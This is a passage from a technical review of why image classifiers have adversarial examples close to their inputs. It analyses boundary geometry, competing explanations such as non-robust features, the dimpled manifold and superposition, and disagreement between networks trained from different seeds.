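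OverFeat doesn't entirely fit the flat picture, because for nearly every image the noisy copies either all kept their label or all lost it. Noise around a single flat boundary can't make all the copies switch, but noise around a curved one can. Suppose the adversarial image lies just inside a ball of radius 10. In so many dimensions, a random step of length 1 is almost exactly at right angles to the radius, so it moves the image outward by about $1/(2 \times 10) = 0.05$. That movement varies by only about 0.003, so practically every step leaves the ball. A misclassified region that bulges gently towards the clean image would have this effect, and Paiton and colleagues measured mean curvature in that direction. The noise may also have included a uniform shift in brightness, which could cause some of the switches.

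### From errors in noise to boundary distance

With stronger noise, errors become frequent enough to count, and the calculation in the table can run in reverse. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image cross a flat boundary, the boundary is at distance

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a 1% error rate under noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. On CIFAR-10 this noise has a typical length of 5.54, but by the formula, the nearest error is only 0.23 away, less than a twentieth of that length.

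They tested the formula on five networks, three for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet. Some were trained normally, some on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network adversarially. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with a gradient attack. Most images lay close to the line that the flat model predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with boundaries farther from the images than its errors in noise would suggest. An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clearer exception, because it resisted small adversarial changes better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

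These experiments also count against the zero-probability conjecture if we apply it to volume. Random noise would never land in a region without volume, yet strong enough noise regularly causes errors. Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices that each contained a clean image, an error caused by noise and an adversarial example. The two errors usually lay in the same misclassified region, which looked like a half-plane, though some slices in their appendix are more complicated.

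Another of their results is more directly relevant to cracks. It uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for misclassified regions of any shape. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ produces errors at a rate $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the *noisy* images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The median distance equals this limit when the boundary is flat, so no other shape with the same error rate gives a larger median distance.

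Thin cracks would bring errors much closer than a flat boundary does. If misclassified sheets 0.001 thick occurred every 0.1 along some direction, they would fill 1% of the space, so the error rate in noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ would be about 1%, as in the flat example. But every point would be within 0.05 of a sheet, whereas the median distance to the flat boundary is 0.23. Ford and colleagues found median distances close to the flat limit for all five networks. This is perhaps the best evidence that finely divided cracks don't account for most of the errors. It isn't conclusive, because a gradient attack may step over a very thin sheet, and the distances were measured from noisy images instead of clean ones.

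Similar theorems cover whole datasets. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a simple artificial dataset on which the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reviews more general results. If the data distribution is "concentrated", most correctly classified inputs lie close to the edge of the error region, and the change needed to reach it becomes vanishingly small relative to the number of dimensions. These results require a distribution spread through many dimensions, and it's unclear how well photographs meet that condition. Ford and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the noise themselves.

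### How much of the space a class fills

An adversarial image of a cat that the network classifies as a ship lies in the network's "ship" region, so the extent of that region also matters. We can estimate the region's dimension by cutting the space with random flat subspaces of increasing dimension and noting when they begin to hit it. The idea comes from flat sets, which normally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space. In three-dimensional space, for example, a random line normally meets a given plane but misses a given line.

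In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) applied this method to the region of inputs that a network assigns to a class with at least 50% probability. Each cut passed through a training image of another class, and an optimiser searched the cut for the input with the highest probability of the target class. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, cuts of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach the region of each of the ten classes, so every region had an effective dimension above 3,000 out of 3,072.

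The effective dimension measures how large a region appears from the starting image. It differs from dimension in the ordinary sense, since by the continuity argument each of these regions contains balls with all 3,072 dimensions. For a ball, the effective dimension is about 3,072 times the square of the ratio between its radius and the distance to its centre. A ball whose radius is a tenth of that distance has an effective dimension of about 31, and to reach 3,000 the radius must be nearly 99% of the distance. The class regions therefore appear enormous from the starting image, but they may also be far from it, because the method as described doesn't limit the pixel values or how far the optimiser can move.

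Across WideResNets of 11 widths, with 15 seeds each, networks with a higher effective dimension were more robust to noise and other corruptions. Wider networks and larger training sets raised the dimension, while training on random labels and averaging the outputs of several independently trained networks lowered it. When only a few networks were averaged, the difference between 3,072 and the effective dimension grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks, as it would if their confident regions had unrelated orientations.

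A later study with two of the same researchers found the opposite relation for adversarial robustness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from images of uniform noise and changed each one until the network gave the target class a probability above 90%. They then computed the participation ratio of the resulting images, which estimates how many directions carry most of their variation:

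$$\frac{(\sum_j \lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$th principal direction. The ratio equals the number of dimensions if all the variances are equal, and 1 if only one is nonzero. For an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10 it was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, as accuracy under attack rose, the ratio fell, to about 250 for the most robust networks, and the distance from random noise to the class region grew. Salvatore and colleagues infer that ordinary networks are fragile because their class regions fill nearly all of the space, which leaves every image close to every class.

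The high ratio for ordinary networks may mostly reflect where the search began. A million images of uniform noise, as many as the study sampled, would give a ratio of about 3,063. If a slight change is enough to make a network confidently classify noise as a cat, the final images are still essentially noise and will have nearly the same ratio whatever the shape of the region. The correlation between the ratio and the distance would then partly result from the method, because the farther the search moves the images, the more it can alter how they vary.

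The 90% threshold also selects a more extreme set of images for robust networks than for ordinary ones, which could reduce the ratio and increase the distance for the robust networks. On test images that they classify correctly, ordinary networks often have a confidence of 95% or more, but robust ones typically have only 60% to 70%. Salvatore and colleagues also use a toy model with elliptical class regions, in which the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region gains dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an ordinary network's boundary can be 0.1 from a photograph, so the toy model leaves most of that closeness unexplained.

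The 2026 paper doesn't cite the 2022 one, and the two may not conflict, because they measure different quantities and different kinds of robustness. But their figures for the photographs in the CIFAR-10 classes differ. Fort and colleagues give a participation ratio of about 260, and Salvatore and colleagues give about 10. With the higher value, the most robust networks would already match real photographs on this measure, and the claim that they remain far from human perception would lose much of its support.

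## Why training leaves the boundary close to the data

Ordinary training puts a network's decision boundary within about 0.1 of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Adversarial training can move the boundary several times farther from clean inputs with the same network design and original images, so neither of these forces it to be that close. Researchers disagree about how ordinary training puts it there.

### How the boundary moves during training

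In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the distance from images to the decision boundary as networks trained. Their main example is a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they used DeepFool to estimate this distance for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

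Before training, the images are very close to the boundary, probably because an untrained network gives all classes nearly equal scores. The average distance rises sharply during the first epoch, then falls, quickly at first and more slowly up to the 40th epoch. The pattern is the same for training and test images.

Overfitting, in which a network fits accidents of its training images that don't carry over to new ones, is a poor explanation for this fall. Overfitting should make the test error rise, but the distance fell while the test error was still improving. A lack of capacity is also a doubtful explanation, because the same network kept a much larger distance when Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with adversarial images. That argument would be stronger if the two trained versions were equally accurate, since a small network might have to give up accuracy to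 become robust.

Misclassified images lie closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and training brings the boundary even closer to them. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that training moves the boundary towards misclassified images to correct them. An image that the boundary has just passed then counts as correct but is still very close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance. They don't think this explains the whole decrease. All the distances are upper bounds, so part of the decrease might also come from DeepFool working better on trained networks. The abstract mentions CIFAR-10, but the paper gives no results for it.

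### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a network's scores respond almost linearly to small changes in the input, because designers choose functions such as ReLU that behave linearly and are easy to train. An image has thousands of values, and each can change slightly without anyone noticing. In a linear score these small changes add up, as in the earlier example with 784 pixels. If they are right, the boundary near an image should be almost flat, and a single step along the sign of the gradient should cross it.

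A single adversarial step can often push an image across the boundary. On CIFAR-10, a step equal to a fifth of the standard deviation of the pixel values gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%. Training on random shifts should give little protection, because they mostly cancel out in a linear score. An MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained with random shifts of the same size as the attack's still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial images.

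Tanay and Griffin object that the clean image's score also grows with the number of pixels, so the ratio of the perturbation's effect to that score stays the same. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that maximizes the gap between the classes, at each size. Fooling it on 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread evenly, both changes come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was hardly any more fragile with fifty times as many pixels.

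They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the noise and weigh the right half evenly. The smallest change that moves an image to the boundary turns its right half grey, and a person would also place that grey image between the classes. Linear behaviour in many dimensions is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

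I think the objection exposes a missing premise more than a false conclusion.

Extra pixels do matter if they carry faint evidence that the classifier uses, unlike those in the enlarged digits, which add no new information. Suppose each image has one visible pixel, with value 1 for a cat and −1 for a ship (measured from mid-grey), and 3,000 faint pixels with values of 0.02 for a cat and −0.02 for a ship. A classifier that weights each pixel by its value in a cat gives a cat the score $1 + 3{,}000 \times 0.02^2 = 2.2$. The weights sum to 61, so lowering every pixel by about 0.036 brings the score to 0, which is the boundary. Without the faint pixels, the visible pixel would have to be lowered by 1.

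*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linear premise. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and the paper reports that an image and its fast-gradient-sign version lie in different regions. The path between them also crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear premise, but it falsifies only the literal version, in which both images share one linear region. The network can still be nearly linear along a path that crosses many regions, and the attack needs only that. The relevant quantity is therefore how much the slope changes along the path.

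### Tilting the boundary where images hardly vary

Tanay and Griffin start instead from the fact that images hardly vary in some directions. Tilting the boundary along such a direction changes almost no labels, so accuracy doesn't prevent the tilt, yet the tilt brings the boundary closer to every image. Suppose the averages of two classes are a distance $D$ apart and a flat boundary passes midway between them. If $\delta$ is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the averages, each average lies at a distance of

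$$\frac{D}{2}\cos\delta$$

from the boundary. In one of their examples, the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the label of only 0.2% of the images, but brings the boundary about six times closer to the averages.

Tanay and Griffin tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s by varying the SVM's regularisation, which limits how closely it fits the training data. With strong regularisation, the angle was about 4 degrees and the adversarial changes looked like a 3 turning into a 7. Weakening it raised the angle to about 83 degrees, and the changes looked like faint noise, as they do for deep networks. They therefore suggest that adversarial examples for deep networks also come from overfitting and that suitable regularisation might remove them.

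The evidence for tilting is strong in linear classifiers, but the evidence linking it to overfitting is much weaker. In another of their experiments, they rescaled the digits so that every direction had equal variance, then chose the regularisation that gave the best performance. The classifier had a test error of 1.5%, yet changes of about $10^{-18}$ fooled it. A boundary can almost touch the data even when the classifier does well on new images. For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues report that several general remedies for overfitting, such as averaging models, don't significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples.

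### A boundary that follows the images

Shamir and colleagues propose a curved version of the tilted boundary. They assume that real images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, the image manifold, and that training corrects the boundary only at the training images. An untrained boundary passes above some of these images and below others. Corrections push it towards the manifold until the two are almost parallel. Training then adds shallow dimples, which put the boundary below the images of one class and above those of the other.

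The boundary stays close to the data because the network's score changes steeply at right angles to the data manifold. This steepness lets the boundary separate neighbouring images with different labels using shallow dimples instead of sharp bends. The shortest adversarial change then leads off the manifold rather than towards the other class, which would explain why it looks like noise.

In their simplest tests, Shamir and colleagues trained two-layer networks on points along a line in the plane and on points in a plane in three dimensions. The boundary moved close to the data within a few epochs and later bent to separate points with different labels. Mickisch and colleagues measured a steep fall in the distance to the boundary after the first epoch, which fits this sequence. It is less clear why the distance keeps falling later, when most images are already on the correct side.

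Under this model, adversarial training should also deepen the dimples. Once they are deep enough, the shortest path across the boundary runs partly along the manifold, so adversarial changes should start to resemble the other class. For example, Paiton and colleagues saw wheel-like shapes on boats labelled as cars.

It is harder to explain why Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular directions that each reached the boundary after a short distance. A two-class boundary that runs parallel to the manifold has one shortest way across, straight up or straight down. Shamir and colleagues expect the "up" directions for different pairs of classes to be roughly perpendicular, but a CIFAR-10 image has only nine rival classes, so this would account for only about nine directions. The dimpled manifold might produce the rest if the boundary also curved around the image in the off-manifold directions,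 but shallow dimples don't obviously have that shape.

### What gradient descent leaves in place

Ordinary training adjusts weights by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the error. For directions in which the training images don't vary at all, simple algebra shows why the score can stay steep. A unit in the first layer of a fully connected network computes $w \cdot x + b$ and passes on the result. By the chain rule, each step changes $w$ by

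$$-\eta \sum_i g_i x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $x_i$ is a training image and $g_i$ is a number that depends on the error. If every training image is zero along some direction, the sum is too, and the unit keeps its random initial weight there.

For example, suppose an image has one useful pixel, with value 1, and 3,000 pixels that are black in every training image. A linear classifier learns a weight of 1 for the useful pixel, while the other weights stay at their initial size, say 0.1. The score is 1 and the weight vector has a length of about 5.6, so the boundary is 0.18 away. If the unused weights were zero, the boundary would be 1 away.

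Melamed and colleagues proved in 2023 that two-layer ReLU networks behave similarly when their training data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights make the networks more robust in directions perpendicular to that subspace. The same algebra applies to Tanay and Griffin's SVMs, whose weight vectors never tilted along directions in which the training images did not vary, because an SVM's weights are a combination of training images and keep nothing from a random initialization. Photographs, however, vary at least slightly in nearly every direction, so leftover initial weights probably don't fully explain why the boundary lies close to them.

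Gradient descent can also leave the boundary close to the data in directions along which the data vary. Imagine 100 tight clusters of images, 50 in each class, whose centres lie at a distance $R$ from the origin in mutually perpendicular directions. The linear classifier with the widest margin has weights equal to the sum of one class's centres minus the sum of the other's. Its boundary is $R/\sqrt{100}$, or $0.1R$, from every centre, because moving an image in a single direction can change every cluster's contribution to its score. A classifier that assigns each image to the class of the nearest centre would have a boundary about $0.71R$ away.

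Frei and colleagues proved a related result for two-layer ReLU networks in 2023. When the data form clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular, gradient descent in the limit of very small steps leads to networks that classify new data well but have adversarial examples close to clean inputs, even though robust networks exist for the same data. The theorem covers small networks and artificial data, but it shows that a boundary can be closer to the data than it needs to be without harmful overfitting.

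### Predictive patterns that people don't use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argue that the boundary is close because of patterns in the photographs. These patterns help predict the label, but people don't use them and small changes can destroy them. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, so networks come to rely on these "non-robust features". An attacker can reverse the patterns and change the predicted label while the picture looks the same. On this account, the boundary should be close in directions that help separate the classes. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reported in 2020 that the distance to the boundary is small only along such directions.

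The best-known test trains a network on images with the wrong labels. In a version that Shamir and colleagues describe, a first network learns to recognise two classes, cats and guacamole. An attack then alters every training image until this network gives it the other label. A fresh network trains only on the altered images with those wrong labels, so every picture that looks like a cat is labelled "guacamole", and vice versa. The fresh network still correctly labels a significant share of the unaltered test images. It must have learned from the alterations, because everything a person can see in the training images is paired with the wrong label.

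Shamir and colleagues offer one interpretation of this, based on the dimpled manifold. In their account, the attack moves cat images to the guacamole side of the first boundary and guacamole images to the cat side. A second boundary that separates the shifted images by their new labels therefore ends up close to the first.

A linear classifier can also pass the test. Let a clean cat be the point $x$ and a clean guacamole be $-x$, and let the attack turn them into $x'$ and $-x'$. The first classifier's weights are proportional to $x$, so it labels $x'$ as guacamole, and the attack succeeds, if $x \cdot x' < 0$. The second classifier is trained with $x'$ labeled as guacamole, so its weights are proportional to $-x'$, and it labels the clean cat correctly if $-x' \cdot x > 0$, which is the same condition. The adversarial changes contain information about the first classifier's weights, so the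 second may partly copy the first one's boundary instead of learning patterns from the photographs. The experiment shows that adversarial changes carry usable information, but not how much of it comes from the data.

### More features than dimensions

One recently proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "has fur", that the layer represents as a direction in the space of its units' outputs. The directions then can't all be perpendicular, so features interfere, and activating one also changes the readings of others. Ordinary images activate few features at once, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can activate many together.

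Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores four classes as the points of the compass. An input has evidence of 1 for north and 0.6 for east, so the layer's readings for north and east are also 1 and 0.6. South is the opposite direction to north, so adding 0.5 to the evidence for south lowers the reading for north to 0.5. The network then classifies the input as east, although the input still has the most evidence for north. With four dimensions, one for each class, the same change would not affect the readings for north and east.

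Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The networks pack more features into those units when each feature is active less often. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features lay in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but the resulting networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

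Evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet directly set how much superposition they have. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's outputs from a few active features at a time, on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. The autoencoders rebuilt outputs more accurately for adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But outputs that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild. In the last layer they examined, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. One would expect this increase if attacks exploit interference, but other kinds of disturbance might also cause it.

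Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which the correct label is always known. Each input holds evidence for several classes, and the label is the class with the most evidence. Linear networks with fewer hidden dimensions than classes had adversarial examples, while 1,000 attempts to find them in networks with as many dimensions as classes produced none. This is good evidence that superposition can be sufficient to cause adversarial examples. The attacks also closely matched the predicted direction (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97), but that is less surprising because the predicted direction in a linear network is the gradient.

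They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They used the angles between the classes' weight vectors to predict how an attack on one class would affect the scores of classes not involved in it. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded on the ten-dimensional version, so interference between the classes in that layer explains little of its vulnerability. Earlier layers may contain superposition that this test doesn't detect. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

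Stevinson and colleagues also trained transformers on CIFAR-10 without the narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, made these networks use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. They infer that regularisation may create vulnerability, the opposite of what Tanay and Griffin hoped. However, the correlation describes the pattern of successful attacks, not the size of the change they need.

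*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with non-robust features. In its experiments, toy networks were given 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. Networks trained adversarially dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four sparsity levels tested, while those trained ordinarily kept all 100 features at the two highest levels. With fewer features to store, the adversarially trained networks needed less superposition.

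The experiment's design largely produces this result. The faint features have values of at most 0.2, while the attack is allowed to change an input by a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4. The attack can therefore erase or imitate any faint feature, so a network gains little by storing such unreliable features. The experiment illustrates how the two accounts could fit together but doesn't establish that image networks work this way.

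### Errors near most images

Some theorems derive adversarial examples from ordinary test error, with no assumptions about training. They show that if the data are "concentrated" and the classifier makes some errors, most images are close to an error. The inequality that Ford and colleagues used for noisy images gives a similar result. These theorems don't predict the boundary's shape, and a flat boundary is consistent with them.

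They limit how far away the errors can be, but they don't explain why ordinary networks have them so close. The adversarially trained network of Paiton and colleagues misclassifies 9.17% of clean photographs, compared with 4.75% for the ordinary one, yet its boundary is several times farther away. If test error determined the distance, the network with more errors would have the closer boundary.

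*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) studies limits on robustness that apply even to classifiers that make no errors on clean inputs. Suppose cat and dog pictures are equally common, and 10% of the cat pictures can be matched one to one with dog pictures within the attacker's reach. The attacker can turn each matched cat picture into its dog picture, and no classifier can give that one image both labels, so every classifier has an error rate of at least 5% under attack. But the attacker has then produced a real picture of a dog, so the true label has changed and the result isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. Such limits matter for large changes but can't explain why imperceptible ones work.

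### Which explanations can hold together

Several of these accounts describe different parts of one process. The linear account concerns how small changes add up, while superposition and the theorems on gradient descent concern which directions the network becomes sensitive to. The example with 3,000 faint pixels fits both the linear account, because the pixels' small effects add up, and the non-robust features account, because the pixels predict the class. Concentration is compatible with all of these accounts because it only limits how far the boundary can be from the data.

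Linear behaviour can't be enough on its own to cause adversarial examples, given Tanay and Griffin's black and white images. Their suggestion that overfitting is the cause also conflicts with the non-robust features explanation. If the network had overfitted, the faint patterns it uses would be accidents of the training images, whereas non-robust features help on new images. The boundary moved closer to the data while test error was still falling, which favours the non-robust features explanation, or at least counts against overfitting as the main cause.

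The dimpled manifold and non-robust features explanations are harder to tell apart. In its strict form, the dimpled manifold explanation places the boundary close to the data in directions where real images don't vary, and such directions can't help predict a label. Shamir and colleagues say that their explanation doesn't necessarily contradict Ilyas and colleagues', and the two can agree if images vary slightly in these directions and that variation helps predict the label. Fawzi and colleagues' measurements on a LeNet are compatible with this, because the differences between photographs had a small but nonzero component in the directions to which the network was most sensitive.

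A direct test would be to find adversarial directions on one set of images and measure where new, unaltered photographs lie along them. If these positions predict the photographs' labels, the directions carry information about the classes. Otherwise, the network's sensitivity to them is more likely to be left over from initialisation or a by-product of how training bends the boundary.

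## Uncertainty regions, where equally accurate models disagree

If part of a network's sensitivity is left over from its initial weights, networks trained from different seeds should be sensitive in partly different directions. Their boundaries should then differ close to the data, so networks with the same design and training data should label some images differently. Shu and colleagues call the places where this happens uncertainty regions.

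### The definition and where it comes from

Let $\mathcal{M} = \{M_1, M_2, \dots\}$ be a set of networks that share a design and training data but have different seeds. An uncertainty region is a set

$$U = \{x : M_i(x) \neq M_j(x) \text{ for some } M_i, M_j \in \mathcal{M}\}$$

that can't be separated into disjoint parts. The points of disagreement normally form several pieces, so the sensible reading is that each connected piece is one region. The networks must have exactly the same design, because adding or removing even one batch-normalisation layer, which rescales the outputs of another layer, changes the boundary.

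Shu and colleagues took the term "uncertainty region" from work on support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM can handle several classes by using one flat boundary per class to separate that class from the others. Each boundary has a margin, a band on either side of it, and the uncertainty region is the area inside these margins. A point there may be close to several boundaries at once, so its label is doubtful.

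The new definition, for neural networks, needs at least two models and ignores distance, whereas the old one, for SVMs, needs only one model and depends on distance. SVM training has essentially one best solution, whatever the seed, so an SVM has no uncertainty regions under the new definition, however wide its margins are.

The definition also doesn't involve the true label or the networks' accuracy. Suppose nine networks are well trained and a tenth has failed and outputs "1" for every image. Every image that the other nine classify as anything else is then in an uncertainty region. The definition is only informative if the networks in $\mathcal{M}$ are about equally accurate.

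### One dissenting model is enough

Even with equally accurate networks, the regions depend on how many networks someone trains. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all possible seeds produce a network that misclassifies a particular image. Among $k$ networks with random seeds, all are right with probability $(1-p)^k$ and all are wrong with probability $p^k$. The image is therefore in an uncertainty region with a probability of at least

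$$1 - (1-p)^k - p^k.$$

The probability of disagreement can be higher, because networks that are all wrong may predict different wrong labels. For an image that either 5% or 95% of seeds misclassify, the formula gives 9.5% with two networks, 40% with ten and 99.4% with 100.

When a network is added to the comparison, any two networks that disagreed at a point still do, so the addition can only enlarge the area of disagreement and shrink the area where all the networks are wrong. With networks trained from enough different seeds, the uncertainty regions include both images that one network in a thousand misclassifies and images that one in a thousand classifies correctly. Adding a network can also change the number of regions. Two straight boundaries that cross create two wedge-shaped regions of disagreement, and a third boundary can join them into one.

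The share of networks that misclassify the image is a better measure. It estimates $p$, and extra seeds make the estimate more precise without biasing it. The table compares the two measures for ten networks, assuming that all networks that misclassify the image give it the same label.

| Networks that are wrong | Share of networks that are wrong | In an uncertainty region? | Share of pairs that disagree |
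|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | Yes | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | Yes | 56% |
| 9 | 90% | Yes | 20% |
| 10 | 100% | No | 0% |

Under this definition, an image is in an uncertainty region whether one, five or nine of the ten networks misclassify it. If an eleventh network labeled the image in the last row correctly, that image would move into an uncertainty region, although the share of wrong networks would fall only from 100% to 91%. Even when all ten networks misclassify an image, a network trained from another seed may classify it correctly. If 75% of seeds led to a misclassification, ten random networks would all be wrong about 6% of the time.

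The share of network pairs that disagree can be computed without the true label, unlike the share of networks that are wrong. But the share of disagreeing pairs is the same whether one of ten networks is wrong or nine are.

### Predictive multiplicity

Researchers who study automated decisions about people have defined this disagreement more carefully. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) starts with a baseline model and considers every model of the same type whose error rate is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. A prediction problem has predictive multiplicity if any of these competing models disagrees with the baseline on any data point. Ambiguity is the share of data points on which at least one competing model disagrees with the baseline, and discrepancy is the largest share on which any single competing model does.

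In a simple example, 100 points sit at the corners of a square, 25 at each, and diagonally opposite corners belong to the same class. A straight boundary can classify at most three corners correctly, so there are four best linear classifiers, each wrong at a different corner. Any two disagree on 50 points, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because every point's predicted label depends on which of the four classifiers we choose.

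Two models can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of images on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. In the square example, the two models reach this limit, with error rates of 25% each and disagreement on 50%. Any two of the fully connected networks that Shu and colleagues trained can disagree on at most 3.6% of the MNIST test images. This limit applies only to the images used to measure the error rates. The same two networks could still disagree on every image in a box of altered digits, where at least one of them may be wrong on each image.

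Marx and colleagues also computed ambiguity and discrepancy for linear classifiers that predict whether a defendant will be rearrested. For each person in the data, they searched for the most accurate classifier whose prediction for that person differs from the baseline's. On one dataset, allowing one percentage point of extra error, the ambiguity was 44% and the discrepancy 17%. They then tried a method that needs less computation, training 1,100 classifiers with different penalties on large weights, and found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. They conclude that this method can find conflicts but can't rule them out.

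If ten networks trained from different random seeds give an input the same label, another equally accurate network may still label it differently. That network matters less if we only want to know how far retraining moves the decision boundary, because ordinary training might rarely produce it.

Later work calls the set of nearly equally accurate models a Rashomon set. A model belongs to the set if its error exceeds that of a reference model by no more than a chosen amount, so membership depends on both the reference and the amount. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) allows any model with satisfactory performance to be the reference, even if it isn't the best one. If we take the most accurate of the ten LeNets as the reference and allow one percentage point of extra error, three of the ten fall outside the set, including the one that Shu and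 colleagues attacked.

The closest match to their experiment is by Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks, including ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST. They varied every random choice in some pools and only one in others, either the initial weights, the order of the training images or which parts of the network to switch off. Within each pool of ResNet-20s, the standard deviation of test accuracy was at most half a percentage point, so these networks were about equally accurate.

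Across the five datasets Apicella and colleagues used, two of which don't contain images, varying the initial weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets than varying the other choices, but more ambiguity. The size of the sets can't explain this result, because larger sets tend to have more ambiguity, as they have more chances to include a model that disagrees. The result fits the idea that initial weights have a lasting effect on the boundary. However, the study measured disagreement on unaltered test inputs, and the effect may be different close to the boundary.

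Some of this newer work also replaces the yes-or-no definition with graded measures. Apicella and colleagues report the share of model pairs that disagree about each test image, as in the last column of the table. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) uses "obscurity", the average rate at which near-optimal models disagree with the most accurate one. Obscurity depends heavily on that one model. If nine of ten networks are wrong about an image and the most accurate network is one of the nine, the image has low obscurity.

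### Low confidence, closeness and Bayesian spread

Papers on adversarial examples also use "uncertainty" for properties that can occur with or without disagreement between networks trained with different random seeds. The most common is low confidence, meaning that the network assigns a low probability to the label it chooses.

The linear classifier for two-pixel images illustrates the difference. Its score for the clean image (0.8, 0.5) is 1, which the logistic function converts to a confidence of 73%. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 10 raises the score to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%. The boundary has not moved, so the image is still 0.2 away from it. Every image keeps its label, so the classifier disagrees with other models on the same images as before.

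Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples come mainly from an "inherent uncertainty" in networks' predictions. They measure it by the gap $\Delta$ between the two highest scores, before the conversion to probabilities. If an attack closes the gap at a rate $g$ per unit of change, the label changes at a size of about

$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \frac{\Delta}{g}.$$

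The error that an attack of size $\varepsilon$ adds is then the share of images with $\Delta/g$ below $\varepsilon$. They derive the distribution of gaps by treating the class scores as independent random numbers. Under this assumption, very small gaps are about as common as slightly larger ones, so the added error should grow in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

The measurements agreed well with this prediction. For small changes of size $\varepsilon$, the added error grew as $\varepsilon$ to a power between 0.9 and 1.3. This held on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for linear models and deep networks, and even for networks trained on shuffled labels. In more than 95% of the successful fast-gradient-sign attacks, the class with the second-highest score was the first to overtake the original one. A shift of 0.2 grey levels was enough to lower the accuracy of the ImageNet networks by 10 to 25 percentage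 points.

This regularity is weaker evidence about uncertainty than Cubuk and colleagues suggest. If images are spread roughly evenly over small distances from a classifier's boundary, doubling a small distance roughly doubles the number of images within it. The added error then grows in proportion to $\varepsilon$, regardless of why the boundary is where it is. The gap $\Delta$ also has to be divided by $g$ to estimate the boundary distance, because multiplying all the scores by 10 makes both $\Delta$ and $g$ ten times larger and leaves their ratio unchanged.

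Cubuk and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that favours confident predictions. This widened the gaps and made the networks more robust to direct attacks, but it didn't significantly help against attacks that had no access to the network. This may be because very confident outputs can make the gradient too small for a direct attack to follow, while the boundary stays about where it was.

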